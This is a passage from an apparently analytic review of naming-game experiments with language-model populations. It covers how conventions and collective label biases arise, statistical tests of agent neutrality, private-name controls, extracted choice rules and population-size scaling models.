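When every agent saw the names in the same order, six SILICA models reached a convention after only 50 interactions. Bin Tareaf kept full records for five of them. In all five, both agents chose the first name in the list in each of the first 20 interactions. Agents choosing at random would match one time in ten, and in the first interaction neither agent had any history.

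Bin Tareaf first concluded that these models retrieve a convention they already have rather than negotiate one. They were also about forty times as fast as the minimal naming game, which took a median of 2,076 interactions. But agents that just picked the first name on the list would have produced the same results. Bin Tareaf therefore ran a control in which each agent saw the names in its own order. This was the follow-up experiment in which the script replaced unreadable replies with random names.

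| | Same list for everyone | Own order for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Five models with full records | 50 interactions | 75 to 129 interactions |
| Gemma 2 | 130 interactions | 250 interactions |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Convention in every run | Convention in two of three runs, taking 14 to 24 times as long |

The five models and Gemma 2 still settled on the same name as before, so they shared a preference for the name itself, and its position in the list had only made agreement faster. One reasoning model, R1-Distill, switched from "A" to "E". Bin Tareaf is inconsistent about its speed, writing in one passage that all eight models in the control slowed down and in another that R1-Distill did not.

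Bin Tareaf now concludes that the agents do negotiate and that the fixed list had hidden it. This is plausible, but the times alone don't establish it. Agents that never influenced one another, but matched a little over 90% of the time throughout, would take roughly 75 to 129 interactions to meet SILICA's 95% rule, because they would only need a lucky stretch. A match rate that rises during the run would be much better evidence of negotiation. The control also changed two things at once, so some of the slowdown may come from the new treatment of unreadable replies.

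### Testing agents with an empty memory

To look for a preference, researchers give the model the game's prompt thousands of times, with no history, and count its choices. Ashery and colleagues did this for the pair Q and M. They treated an agent as unbiased unless a statistical test gave a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability that a neutral agent would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. The last column below adds the range of true preferences consistent with each count, at the 95% confidence level.

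| Model | Draws | Share choosing M | p-value | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 5,000 | 48.7% | 0.068 | 47.3% to 50.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 10,000 | 50.8% | 0.116 | 49.8% to 51.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10,000 | 50.2% | 0.757 | 49.2% to 51.1% |
| Llama 2 | 10,000 | 50.1% | 0.849 | 49.1% to 51.1% |

(The published counts for Llama 2 are 5,010 and 4,090. The second is almost certainly a misprint for 4,990, which gives the published p-value.)

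All four models pass, but their results are compatible with small preferences as well as with neutrality. A neutral agent would produce a split as uneven as Llama 3.1's about one time in nine, so there is little reason to call the model biased. But an agent that picks M 51.5% of the time could easily have produced the same count.

This kind of test is also easier to pass with a smaller sample. Ashery and colleagues collected only 5,000 draws from Llama 3, compared with 10,000 from the other models. If they had found the same 48.7% in 10,000 draws, the p-value would have been about 0.01 and Llama 3 would have failed.

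With more labels, researchers use a chi-squared test, which adds up how far each label's count is from an even share. In Ashery and colleagues' pool of ten letters, Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed, but Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 had clear preferences. One of the two models that passed was tested on only 4,500 draws.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert made the same check on their own ten letters, with 2,000 draws from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their chi-squared statistic was 4.35, about half the average for a model that chooses evenly. This is good evidence against a strong favourite, but weaker evidence against a slight one. If the model picked one letter 12% of the time and the others equally often, the test would detect it with 2,000 draws only about half the time.

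### Showing that a preference is small

An equivalence test assumes that the agent has a preference large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. The researcher first decides how large that is, which sets a margin, such as one percentage point either side of 50%. The agent passes only if the data rule out a preference at least that large in both directions, which requires the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely within the margin. (The interval is 90% because each direction gets its own 5% chance of error.) Bin Tareaf uses equivalence tests to compare models with people, with most of the margins fixed before the first run, and the same method can test whether an agent is neutral between labels.

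By this standard, the four models are no longer alike. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 would pass with a margin of one point, Claude only narrowly. Llama 3.1 would need a margin of about 1.6 points and Llama 3 about 2.5. A small sample now makes the test harder to pass, because it widens the interval.

The number of draws needed for a margin of δ is roughly

n = (1.645 + 1.645)² × 0.25 / δ².

The first 1.645 keeps the chance of wrongly passing a biased agent at 5%. The second gives a neutral agent a 90% chance of passing. The 0.25 is the variance of a single choice between two equally likely labels. For a margin of half a percentage point, δ is 0.005 and n is about 108,000 draws. A margin of one point requires about 27,000 draws, and a margin of two points about 6,800.

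A run with 24 agents and 15 population rounds takes 720 calls to the model, so 108,000 draws take about as many calls as 150 runs. Whether half a point is strict enough depends on population size, since *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* found that larger populations amplify a preference more. Even agents with no measurable favourite can form populations that regularly settle on the same label, so an equivalence test can rule out only one source of bias.

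### Reading the probabilities directly

Researchers can avoid the sampling problem if they can see the model's next-token probabilities. Two single-token labels can be listed in two orders, so two calls are enough to find the agent's exact preference. Ten labels have about 3.6 million orders, so researchers still have to sample orders, but each call gives them the probabilities of all ten labels instead of one choice.

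The probabilities have to come from the same agent that plays the game, at the same temperature. This is harder with reasoning models, because the probability of an answer depends on the reasoning they write before it. Hayler and colleagues had to switch reasoning off to read the probabilities of three open models in the cat-and-dog game. Two of the models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, then played much worse than they had with reasoning on, so their probabilities did not describe how they play when they reason.

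Ashery and colleagues read exact probabilities from the base version of Llama 3.1, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The model chose Q over M with probability 52.5%, which they considered biased. They then tried random six-character strings until they found a pair, "XtmT2C" and "hsa1P6", with probabilities of 49.4% and 50.6%. They required the Jensen-Shannon distance from an even split to be less than 0.005, and applied the same threshold to the random strings used by populations of Llama 3 agents.

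The Jensen-Shannon distance measures how different two probability distributions are. The calculation first averages the two distributions, then measures how far each one is from that average, using a standard quantity from information theory called relative entropy. The mean of the two results is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and its square root is the distance. If an agent picks one of two labels with probability ½ + d, and d is small, then compared with an even split

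divergence ≈ d²/2, and distance ≈ d/√2.

A distance of 0.005 therefore corresponds to a d of about 0.007, which allows probabilities between 49.3% and 50.7%. People sometimes confuse distance with divergence, but a divergence of 0.005 corresponds to a d of 0.1, which would allow probabilities between 40% and 60%.

Ashery and colleagues' decisions show that they meant the distance, which is the square root of the divergence. They rejected the pair with a 52.5% preference for Q. Its distance is about 0.018, well over the threshold, but its divergence is only 0.0003, which would have passed easily. The pair they accepted has a distance of about 0.004.

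This is a strict criterion if the probabilities are exact. If they are estimated from sampled choices, some biased pairs would pass by luck. With 10,000 draws, a pair with a true split of 51.5% to 48.5% would appear to meet the threshold about one time in twenty. Someone who screened twenty such pairs and kept whichever passed would probably end up with a biased one. Testing the chosen pair again with fresh draws would usually reveal the bias.

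### Giving each agent its own names for the labels

A stronger control would make it impossible for a shared favourite to produce agreement, however strong it was. The script would keep two internal labels, 1 and 2, and each agent would see them under its own private names:

| | Internal label 1 | Internal label 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 sees** | F | Q |
| **Agent 2 sees** | Q | F |

If both agents prefer F and pick it, agent 1 has chosen label 1 and agent 2 has chosen label 2, so their choices don't match. Before each agent's next turn, the script translates the partner's choice into that agent's own names. Each agent therefore reads that it picked F and its partner picked Q.

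Two agents that each pick F 90% of the time match in 82% of pairings when F means the same thing to both. With private names, they match 82% of the time if they happen to have the same names and 18% if they have opposite ones, which averages 50%. With W labels and random names, agents with no history match 1/W of the time on average, whatever the model prefers. Private names also prevent agents from agreeing by sorting the labels alphabetically, because the same alphabetical position corresponds to different internal labels for different agents. The script still has to shuffle each agent's list, or the agents could agree by picking the same position.

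The idea comes from research on how separately trained agents can cooperate the first time they meet. One method, other-play, trains agents not to rely on arbitrary differences between equivalent options, since a new partner may have settled on a different option. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a related problem, the label-free coordination game, in which agents face relabelled versions of the same task.

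Hayler and colleagues tested private names on pairs of language models. In their game Permuted Levers, two players choose among five numbered levers for ten rounds and score whenever they pull the same one. Each player has its own random numbering, fixed for the whole game. The players know this but don't know either numbering. On average, random choices would match in two of the ten rounds, while two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast matched in 6.1 and two copies of GPT-5.2 in 7.2.

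These scores are well above chance, but they do not require sophisticated play. Two players who choose at random until they match, and then stay with that lever, would match in about 6.4 rounds. The result shows that copies of a model can coordinate through shared history when they cannot use a shared favourite. But a pair only has to repeat its first success, while members of a population keep meeting partners who may have succeeded with a different choice.

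No one appears to have published a naming game that uses private names in a whole population of language models, though it would require only a small change to the script. If the script drew new names for every run, each internal label would be equally likely to win, by symmetry. Researchers could no longer study which label a population favours, but they would know that any agreement came from the agents' interactions. The agents would still share habits, such as repeating whatever worked last time, and any knowledge of the published experiments.

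A failure to agree would be harder to interpret. If every agent strongly prefers F, and F means label 1 to half of them and label 2 to the other half, the two halves favour different labels. The agents might have agreed easily without such strong preferences.

The script could avoid this by drawing new private names for every prompt and rewriting the agent's whole history to match. This would confuse human players, but a language model retains nothing between calls, so it would see a consistent history in each prompt. Over many prompts, an agent that prefers the name F would then favour each internal label equally. The method would also cancel preferences that appear only once an agent has some history, which a test with an empty memory cannot detect.

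## Measuring collective bias and tracing it to its source

Researchers use the term collective bias when a population of language models settles on one label more often, over many runs, than individual bias would predict. This can happen even when a lone agent has no preference. To measure it, they run the same game many times from empty memories, count how often each label becomes the convention, and compare the counts with a lone agent's choices.

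The result depends on what we assume a lone agent's preference predicts. One simple assumption is that the label leading after everyone's first choice wins. If each of 24 agents picks M with probability 50.8%, M would then win about 53% of runs, counting ties as half. A preference that acts on every choice has a larger effect. Ashery and colleagues simulated a two-label minimal naming game in which agents that knew both labels leaned towards one of them by a fixed amount. They report that even a small lean led inevitably to consensus on that label. Populations without language models can therefore amplify a preference too. It is harder to explain why a population would consistently settle on one label from a neutral start, or on the label that lone agents disfavour.

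### Ten letters

With all four models, some letters won more often than others in the standard game of ten letters and 24 agents. The favoured letters differed between models and included some that lone agents had picked relatively rarely.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. Lone Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agents already preferred some letters, so the populations may only have amplified those preferences. The two models whose lone agents showed no preference had the fewest runs. Even if all ten letters were equally likely to win, at least one would win five or more of 20 runs over a third of the time, so a moderately uneven count from so few runs is weak evidence of bias.

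### Q against M

The two-label game gives a much clearer result because every model passed the neutrality test and had 40 runs. The table's last column gives the range of true winning rates consistent with the count.

| Model | Lone agents choosing M | Runs that settled on M | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 91% to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 91% to 100% |
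| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 76% to 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 48% to 79% |

If both labels had equal chances, M would win all 40 runs about once in a trillion experiments. Any small preferences the agents may have had when alone are also unlikely to explain the result, because with Llama 3 any such preference was for Q, the label that never won.

The evidence of collective bias is much weaker for Claude. Two equally likely labels would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The Claude populations were also unbiased by the standard that Ashery and colleagues applied to lone agents, although the paper reports collective bias for all four models. If M's true share with Claude is 65%, a 90% chance of detecting the difference from 50% would require about 110 runs.

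Llama 3 populations also played with three other pairs. They settled on X over Y and Alice over Bob in all 40 runs, but on F over J in only 24, which could easily be chance. In all four pairs, the label that won more often comes earlier in the alphabet, though with so few pairs this may be a coincidence. Ashery and colleagues also ran 20 games for each of several pairs of random strings, after checking that lone agents had almost no preference between them. The populations still favoured one string, so collective bias does not require labels with a familiar meaning.

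These results show that a convention can form through mutual influence without being very arbitrary. Llama 3.1 agents started out neutral and ended up unanimous, so they must have influenced one another. But M won every time, so the outcome was hardly arbitrary on O'Connor's measure.

### How one agent reacts to its history

To find the cause, Ashery and colleagues recorded how a Llama 3.1 agent chooses after each short history. After one interaction there are four possibilities:

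| Agent played | Partner played | Agent plays M next |
|---|---|---|
| Q | M | 95.1% |
| M | Q | 0.5% |
| Q | Q | 0.3% |
| M | M | 99.0% |

The agent almost always repeats its choice after a success and switches after a failure. The four probabilities average 48.7%, which Ashery and colleagues treat as neutral (p = 0.110).

The average hides a difference between the labels. An agent that fails with M switches to Q 99.5% of the time, while one that fails with Q switches to M only 95.1% of the time. The reported p-value implies a sample of about 4,000 choices, or roughly 1,000 for each history, so a gap this large is almost certainly real. The agent's reactions therefore already favour Q at its second interaction. Ashery and colleagues point out that predicting the winner from this stage would give the wrong label.

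The direction changes at the third interaction. Two interactions have sixteen possible histories, but an agent with these habits mostly encounters eight of them, each about equally often if its partners choose evenly between Q and M. The next table groups these eight into mirror pairs, where one history is the other with Q and M swapped throughout. "Q–M" means that the agent played Q and its partner played M. If the agent's habit were neutral, the two percentages in each row would be equal.

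| History | Plays M next | Mirror history | Plays Q next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q–M, then M–Q | 54.9% | M–Q, then Q–M | 15.2% |
| Q–M, then M–M | 100.0% | M–Q, then Q–Q | 99.6% |
| Q–Q, then Q–M | 93.6% | M–M, then M–Q | 84.1% |
| M–M, then M–M | 99.9% | Q–Q, then Q–Q | 98.9% |

Subtracting the right-hand percentages from 100% converts them to probabilities of picking M. The eight probabilities of M then add up to 4.506, so the agent picks M an average of 56.3% of the time.

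Almost four fifths of the excess over 50% comes from the top row. In these histories, the agent failed, switched to its partner's label, and failed again because the next partner was using the label the agent had just given up. The usual response would be to switch back, which the agent does 84.8% of the time when that means returning to M, but only 45.1% of the time when it means returning to Q.

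A preference of six percentage points can decide every run because it reinforces itself. Once agents pick M more often than Q, their partners succeed more often with M, and agents nearly always repeat a choice that succeeded. Ashery and colleagues consider 56.3% a conservative estimate because a new agent will also meet experienced partners who already favour M.

None of this explains why the model treats the two letters differently, but a related experiment suggests that models can favour a letter itself rather than its place in a list. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), a model playing repeated games with actions named A and B gave too much probability to A, and it still did so when the researchers reversed the order of the two letters.

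### A model without instruction tuning

Training a model to follow instructions, known as instruction tuning, could explain why it reacts unevenly to histories. Ashery and colleagues tested this on the base version of Llama 3.1, using "XtmT2C" and "hsa1P6", the two random strings between which it was almost neutral when its memory was empty.

After one interaction, the model chose "hsa1P6" 63.0% of the time, averaged over the four possible histories. For the third interaction, the reported average is 59.2%, although the sixteen listed probabilities average 62.7%. Both averages show the preference, and Ashery and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning cannot be responsible for collective bias.

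That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because they measured the base model's choices after short histories but did not run a population of base models. The base model also behaves very differently from the tuned one. It chose "hsa1P6" more than half the time after each of the four one-interaction histories, even when both players had just succeeded with the other label. After two successes in a row with "hsa1P6", it chose that label only 77.5% of the time, whereas the tuned model repeated a label after two successes about 99% of the time. A population of base models might favour "hsa1P6" without ever fully agreeing on it.

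### Extracting the whole choice rule

With a window of five interactions, an agent's choice rule covers 1,365 possible histories, far more than the few above. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, which appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and in the journal *PNAS* in August 2026, describes how to extract the entire rule. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli wrote it with the physicist Romualdo Pastor-Satorras. For each history, the team did the following:

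1. They wrote the history into the usual prompt, which tells the model to put its label at a fixed place in the answer.
2. They gave the model the text up to that place and read the scores, called logits, that it assigns to every possible next token.
3. They kept only the scores of the two permitted words and converted them into probabilities.

If the words M and Q have scores w_M and w_Q, and the temperature is T, the probability of M is

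P(M) = e^(w_M/T) / (e^(w_M/T) + e^(w_Q/T)).

The probability of each word depends only on the difference between the scores. At the team's temperature of 0.5, a difference of 0.1 gives the higher-scoring word a probability of 55%, and a difference of 1 gives it 88%.

The team checked the method on Microsoft's Phi-4 with the words "his" and "her". For each of the 64 full histories of three interactions, they compared the extracted probability with 1,000 ordinary answers. Four of the 64 differed significantly at the 5% level, and chance would produce about three. In all four, the same word was more likely by both measures. They also compared populations simulated from the extracted rules with populations that called the model at every turn, for three combinations of model and word pair. The winning shares agreed closely, though there were only 20 or 50 live runs per population size.

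The extracted rule leaves out any reasoning a model does before it answers. This matters most for QwQ-32B, one of the four models the team studied, because Alibaba designed it to reason at length.

### Amplified, created and reversed preferences

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* extracted rules from Phi-4, QwQ-32B, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 for eleven pairs of words. The researchers then ran 1,000 games with 24 agents for each combination of model and word pair. They counted a lone agent as neutral if its choices were within about 0.7 percentage points of an even split. The paper reports that interaction changed the agents' preferences in three ways.

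In **amplification**, the population favours the same word as a lone agent does, but more strongly. Populations of Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o showed this with "American" and "Mexican", settling mostly on "Mexican".

**Creation.** Lone agents are neutral, but the population favours one word. With "White" and "African", populations of both models favoured "African".

In a **reversal**, the population settles on the word that lone agents disfavour. Lone agents on both models preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of these agents settled on "gay" more often.

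The minimal naming game with a fixed preference produces only amplification, because the preference always favours the same label. A language model's preference, however, can change with its history. For example, the Llama 3.1 agent choosing between Q and M leaned towards Q after one interaction and towards M after two.

Llama populations settled on the same word almost every time for each pair, while GPT-4o populations showed only mild collective bias. QwQ was close to neutral as a lone agent, but its populations ranged from nearly balanced to strongly biased. Phi-4 was closest to the minimal game's predictions, yet departed strongly from them for five of the eleven pairs. Lone agents with empty memories had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his" in all four models, so testing them would not have predicted that QwQ and Phi-4 populations favoured "her" while Llama and GPT-4o populations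 favoured "his".

The team found the same three patterns with other temperatures, memory lengths and payoffs. In another version, agents also exchanged short written reasons for their choices. Collective bias again arose from neutral agents, but the team has not yet established whether reversal also occurs in this version.

The team chose the words for their social meaning, which gives up the control that arbitrary labels provide. All eleven pairs come from CrowS-Pairs, a collection of sentences for testing models for social stereotypes. Both words in a pair still earn the same points, but a model may react to a history full of "straight" or "White" in ways it learned from text about those groups, or from training meant to prevent prejudiced answers. The team acknowledges that it cannot separate the effects of the original training text, later training and the prompt.

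The experiments with Q and M and with random strings show that agents with no individual bias can develop a collective one when the labels mean nothing. There is no comparable evidence for reversal, in which a population settles on the label its agents individually disfavour. The closest case is Llama 3, whose agents leaned slightly towards Q when tested alone while its populations always chose M, but that lean was too small to distinguish from chance. Extracting choice rules for a few dozen pairs of random strings would test directly for reversal.

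### Whether a single agent shows the bias

Ashery and colleagues write that collective biases can emerge "even when agents exhibit no bias individually". They repeat the point in their reply to Barrie and Törnberg, attributing the bias to interaction and the accumulation of memory. NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, puts it more strongly in its announcement of the *PNAS* paper, describing groups of agents as "inventing one from nothing".

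The claim is true of agents with empty memories, but it is false if it means that nothing in a single agent's behavior favours either label. The 84.8% and 45.1% above are one agent's probabilities after two particular histories, and anyone with access to the model could measure them without simulating a population of agents.

If the script treats the labels alike, collective bias can arise only when agents favour a label after at least some histories. If agents were neutral after every history, exchanging Q and M throughout a run would leave the probability of each choice unchanged. Every run that ends on M would then be exactly as probable as its counterpart that ends on Q, so each label would win half of the runs that reach agreement.

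The population still determines which histories agents encounter and how often, and it compounds the effect because each agent's choice becomes part of another agent's history. Predicting the winner requires accounting for both. A researcher who knew only how the Llama 3.1 agent reacts to a single interaction would expect Q to win. Predicting that M wins requires the complete choice rule and a simulation of the population or an equivalent calculation.

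*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* tested how much the pattern of meetings matters by keeping the same extracted choice rules and changing who meets whom. In 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won most runs on every network. In most cases, the direction of the bias therefore seems to depend much more on how agents react than on which agents meet.

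This makes "emergent" an ambiguous description of collective bias. The unanimous preference for M appears only in the population, and a lone agent with no history does not have it. But the uneven reactions that cause it come from training and are the same in every copy of the model. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) distinguishes neutral drift from "selection", a systematic asymmetry that favours one outcome, and the Llama results with Q and M are clearly selection.

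### Separating habits from preferences

An extracted choice rule lets researchers remove the preference and keep everything else. The method below is a proposal that no published naming game appears to have used.

Write q(s) for the probability that an agent picks M after history s, and s′ for the mirror history. A neutral agent would pick M after s exactly as often as it picks Q after s′. Averaging those two probabilities gives a neutral version of the rule:

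neutral(s) = [q(s) + 1 − q(s′)] / 2.

What remains is the agent's lean towards M:

lean(s) = [q(s) + q(s′) − 1] / 2.

The neutral version and the lean add up to q(s). For example, after the history Q–M, then M–Q, the agent picks M with probability 0.549, and after the mirror history it picks Q with probability 0.152. The neutral version is the average of these two probabilities, 0.35, and the remaining 0.20 is the lean. A neutral agent would pick M 35% of the time after this history and 65% of the time after its mirror image. Adding the lean to each gives the observed 55% and 85%.

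Applied to the published probabilities for Llama 3.1, the method gives this:

| What the agent remembers | Neutral habit | Lean towards M |
|---|---|---|
| One failure | Switches 97.3% of the time | −2.2 points |
| One success | Repeats 99.4% | −0.4 |
| A failure, a switch, another failure | Switches back 65% | +19.9 |
| A failure, then a success | Repeats 99.8% | +0.2 |
| A success, then a failure | Switches 88.9% | +4.8 |
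| Two successes | Repeats 99.4% | +0.5 |

The agent's habits are strong, and its lean toward one label is usually tiny. The lean is large only after two failures in a row, when the agent's history gives it little reason to prefer either label.

Researchers could then rerun the population with the neutral version of the rule. If the script is correct, each label would win half the runs that reach agreement. The main result would be whether the agents still agree, and how quickly. If they do, their habits are enough to produce a convention, and the lean only decides which label it will be. If they do not, the original agreement depended on a shared preference. Restoring the lean for one kind of history at a time would then show which reactions cause the collective bias.

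For Llama 3.1 with Q and M, the neutral habits look easily strong enough to produce agreement. The neutral version of the base model, however, would repeat its last label 58% of the time after a success and 56% after a failure. Such agents barely respond to their partners, so a population of them would probably not agree at all, assuming longer histories do not change their behavior.

Averaging the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities gives 0.32 rather than 0.35 for the example above. Both versions are neutral, so a careful study would check that its conclusions hold with either.

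A live version does not need access to the model's probabilities, because drawing new private names for every prompt has the same effect. With two labels, the script swaps Q and M with probability one half. Averaged over these random swaps, the agent's choices follow exactly the neutral rule given by the formula. With ten labels, the script would pick one of the 3.6 million possible renamings at random for each prompt, which is much easier than averaging over all of them.

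The closest published work is on a different game. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed copies of a model on a square grid, each holding the answer "yes" or "no". The script repeatedly picked an agent, told it the answers of its four neighbours and asked which state it would like to have. To probe the models' preference for "yes", De Nobili ran the game both normally and with the two words exchanged. He also split the agents' behavior into two parts by fitting the formula

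log-odds of "yes" = 2(h + Jk),

where k is the number of neighbours answering "yes" minus the number answering "no". The number h measures the agent's own preference, and J measures how strongly it follows its neighbours.

In all three models that De Nobili tested, h was much larger than J. For Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) at the lowest temperature, h was about 2.8 and J about 0.35. When all four neighbours answer "no", k is −4 and the log-odds of "yes" are 2(2.8 − 1.4) = 2.8, so the agent still answers "yes" about 94% of the time. The agents on the grid ended up largely in agreement, but mostly because they shared a preference.

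That does not mean agreement in naming games has the same cause. De Nobili's agents had no reward for matching and no memory, and a model may well have a strong preference between "yes" and "no". Still, both games can end in near-unanimity, and only the agents' reactions show the difference. A single number like h would not be enough for a naming game, because the lean in the table above changes direction from one history to another.

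### Whether human groups show it too

Ashery and colleagues describe collective bias as apparently specific to language models and call for further tests on people. The evidence so far does not settle whether human groups show it too. The abstract of Baronchelli's (2025) talk, *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in human and LLM populations*, attributes spontaneous norms and tipping points to human groups but mentions collective bias only in connection with language models, although the title suggests findings about both. Centola and Baronchelli ran naming games with people, but with too few repetitions to show whether some names win more often than chance would predict.

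Other research on groups offers little guidance. In *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, Toyokawa and Gaissmaier had people make risky choices in groups of two to eight. Learning from others weakened people's tendency to avoid risks that would pay off. Interaction can therefore reduce individual bias, but in that task one option was better than the other, and people could discover this from the results. No label is better in a naming game, so there is no such correction.

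Human groups probably have some collective bias, since having none would require people to react to every name in exactly the same way. There is reason to expect less of it than among language models, because people differ and one person's lean towards a name may cancel another's, whereas copies of a model all lean the same way after the same history. A test would need many repeated games and a separate sample of people who choose a name once without playing.

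## Telling chance from weak preference by changing the population size

Llama 3.1 populations settled on M every time because the agents leaned towards M after certain histories. But a population can also agree when its agents have no preference, whatever they remember. Chance then determines the winner, and each label wins an equal share of runs. When agents have a weak preference, both that preference and chance affect the outcome. Chance matters less in larger populations, so researchers can separate the two effects by running the same game at several population sizes.

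### How agreement arises without a preference

In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (March 2026), Hidenori Tanaka of Harvard University and NTT Research presents a simple model of agreement by luck. Each of N agents holds a probability for every label. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker picks one label according to its probabilities, and a randomly chosen listener moves a fraction α of the way towards that label. If the listener's probability for F is x, then

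- after hearing F, it becomes (1 − α)x + α;
- after hearing another label, it becomes (1 − α)x.

The speaker doesn't change. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the adaptation rate.

Suppose 24 agents all give F and Q a probability of 50%, and α is 0.2. If the first speaker says F, the listener's probability for F rises to 60%, which raises the population's average to 50.4%. Saying Q would have lowered the average to 49.6%. Nothing pulls the average back to 50%, because the next speaker may be the agent that now leans towards F. The average therefore wanders at random until almost every agent gives the same label a probability near 100%. It then stays there, because agents hardly ever say the other label.

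Now suppose that speakers pass on their full probabilities instead. A listener at 50% receives "50% F, 50% Q" and stays at 50%, so the population remains undecided forever. If the agents start with different probabilities, they average them and reach a compromise, not a convention. The symmetry breaks only because speakers have to express an uncertain state as a single label. Tanaka calls this process memetic drift, after the genetic drift by which a gene variant can take over a population by chance alone.

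The same reasoning gives the speed. Tanaka measures agreement by U, the sum of the squares of the population's average probabilities. With two labels, U is 0.5 at a tie and 1 at consensus. If the average for F is 0.5 + d, then U = 0.5 + 2d², which rises whether d is positive or negative. The first message moves the average by α/(2N), so it raises U by α²/(2N²). With K labels the rise is

(α²/N²)(1 − 1/K).

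Early movement towards agreement therefore falls with the square of the population size.

A random walk with steps of size s needs about 1/s² steps to cover a distance of one. The steps here are of size α/N, so consensus takes about N²/α² interactions, or N/α² population rounds. Doubling the population therefore quadruples the interactions needed and doubles the rounds. If each speaker names m independently chosen labels instead of one, some of the randomness averages out and consensus takes m times as long.

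When α is 1, listeners copy what they hear. An interaction then leaves a label's share unchanged on average, and the share always ends at 0 or 1, so the probability that a label wins exactly equals its share at the start. Copying alone therefore never amplifies a preference in the first choices. If agents with no history pick M 50.8% of the time, M wins 50.8% of runs, whether there are 24 agents or 24,000.

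### Tests without rewards

Tanaka tested the model on GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each agent saw the last ten labels it had heard and chose among three meaningless five-letter strings, listed in a freshly shuffled order. The prompt stated that both players were naming the same thing but offered no points for matching. Populations ranged from 2 to 32 agents, with five runs of 30 population rounds at each size. After each round, the script polled every agent for a label without adding the answers to any agent's memory, and counted the population as agreed once U reached 0.9.

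With both models, early movement fell roughly as 1/N² and the time to consensus grew roughly as N². One value of α per model fit the curves for all population sizes. In a separate test with four GPT-4o agents and ten labels, early movement also fell about as 1/m when speakers named up to four labels at once. Minegishi and colleagues later repeated the game with 24 Haiku 4.5 agents, and each of the three strings won some runs.

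The exact power of N is less certain, because the way Tanaka measured consensus could distort the times for the smallest and largest populations. Two agents choosing at random among three strings agree a third of the time, which is enough to meet the threshold, so the smallest populations may appear to reach consensus faster than they do. In the largest populations, some runs may have ended before the agents agreed. Even pure copying, the fastest case in the model, takes about 0.8N² interactions on average with three equally likely labels, or about 830 for 32 agents, and the runs ended at 960. Tanaka averaged only the runs that ended in agreement, which leaves out the slowest ones.

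Other experiments mostly find that consensus time grows more slowly than N²:

| Population | Agents | Interactions to consensus grow as |
|---|---|---|
| Pure copying (theory) | any | N² |
| Minimal naming game (theory) | large | N^1.5 |
| GPT-4o and Haiku 4.5, in Tanaka's game | 2 to 32 | about N² |
| Mixed models, in Minegishi and colleagues' game | 3 to 24 | N^1.3 to N^1.4 |
| Mistral 7B, in De Nobili and colleagues' game | 50 to 150 | about N^1.3 |
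| Llama 3.1 8B, in the same game | 50 to 150 | N^1.3 at low temperature, N² at the highest |

A power below two suggests that agents amplify a label's lead instead of just reproducing it. Minegishi and colleagues found direct evidence of this by comparing what agents said with what was in their memories. By their fitted formula, if one label makes up 60% of a Gemma 4 agent's memory, the agent says that label 72% to 77% of the time, depending on the model's size, compared with 60% in Tanaka's basic model.

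When agents exaggerate the lead of whichever label is ahead, they agree faster, but chance still determines which label wins. The speed of agreement is therefore weak evidence of whether they have a favourite.

### When a small preference takes over

Tanaka also had GPT-4o agents choose between "Dog" and "Cat". The winner varied from run to run with eight agents but was always "Cat" with 800.

To explain this, Tanaka gives speakers a small preference that multiplies the odds of the favoured label by e^h in every message. A speaker otherwise equally likely to say either label then says the favoured one with probability e^h/(1 + e^h). Chance takes about N/α² population rounds to bring the population to agreement, whereas the preference takes about 1/(αh). The ratio of the first time to the second is Nh/α. When this ratio is much smaller than one, the population agrees by chance before the preference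 has had much effect, and when it is much larger, the preference determines which label wins.

With m labels per message, the chance that the favoured label wins is approximately

1 / (1 + exp(−mNh/α)).

The change from mostly luck to mostly preference comes at around α/(mh) agents.

As an example, take the 50.8% of lone Llama 3.1 agents' choices that went to M. The odds are 0.508/0.492, and the logarithm of the odds gives h ≈ 0.032. With one label per message, the formula predicts that M wins this often:

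| Agents | α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 58% |
| 8 | 56% | 78% |
| 24 | 68% | 98% |
| 100 | 96% | over 99.9% |

Both values of α are only illustrations. Nobody has measured α for Ashery and colleagues' game. The formula also comes from a game without rewards, where agents have less reason to repeat a label that worked.

The formula is also inaccurate for the α = 1 column. It assumes that agents have similar probabilities at any moment, which holds when α is small. At α = 1, each agent gives the last label it heard a probability of 100%, which multiplying the odds cannot change. The preference acts only until each agent has listened once, so in the model itself M would win 50.8% of runs at any population size. The approximation is much better at α = 0.2, where allowing for differences between agents lowers the 98% to about 96%.

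In this model, a preference too small for most tests to detect can decide nearly every run. Even if an equivalence test has shown that a lone agent is within half a percentage point of neutral, the agent could still prefer one label 50.5% of the time. That label would win about nine runs in ten with 24 agents and α = 0.2, and practically every run with 200 agents. For the same assurance in a population ten times as large, the test would need a margin a tenth as wide, which takes a hundred times as many draws.

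The Dog and Cat runs fit this pattern, but they do not test the formula's numerical predictions, because Tanaka did not separately measure how strongly GPT-4o prefers "Cat". The labels are also ordinary words, so a preference between them is unsurprising.

### Larger populations of four models

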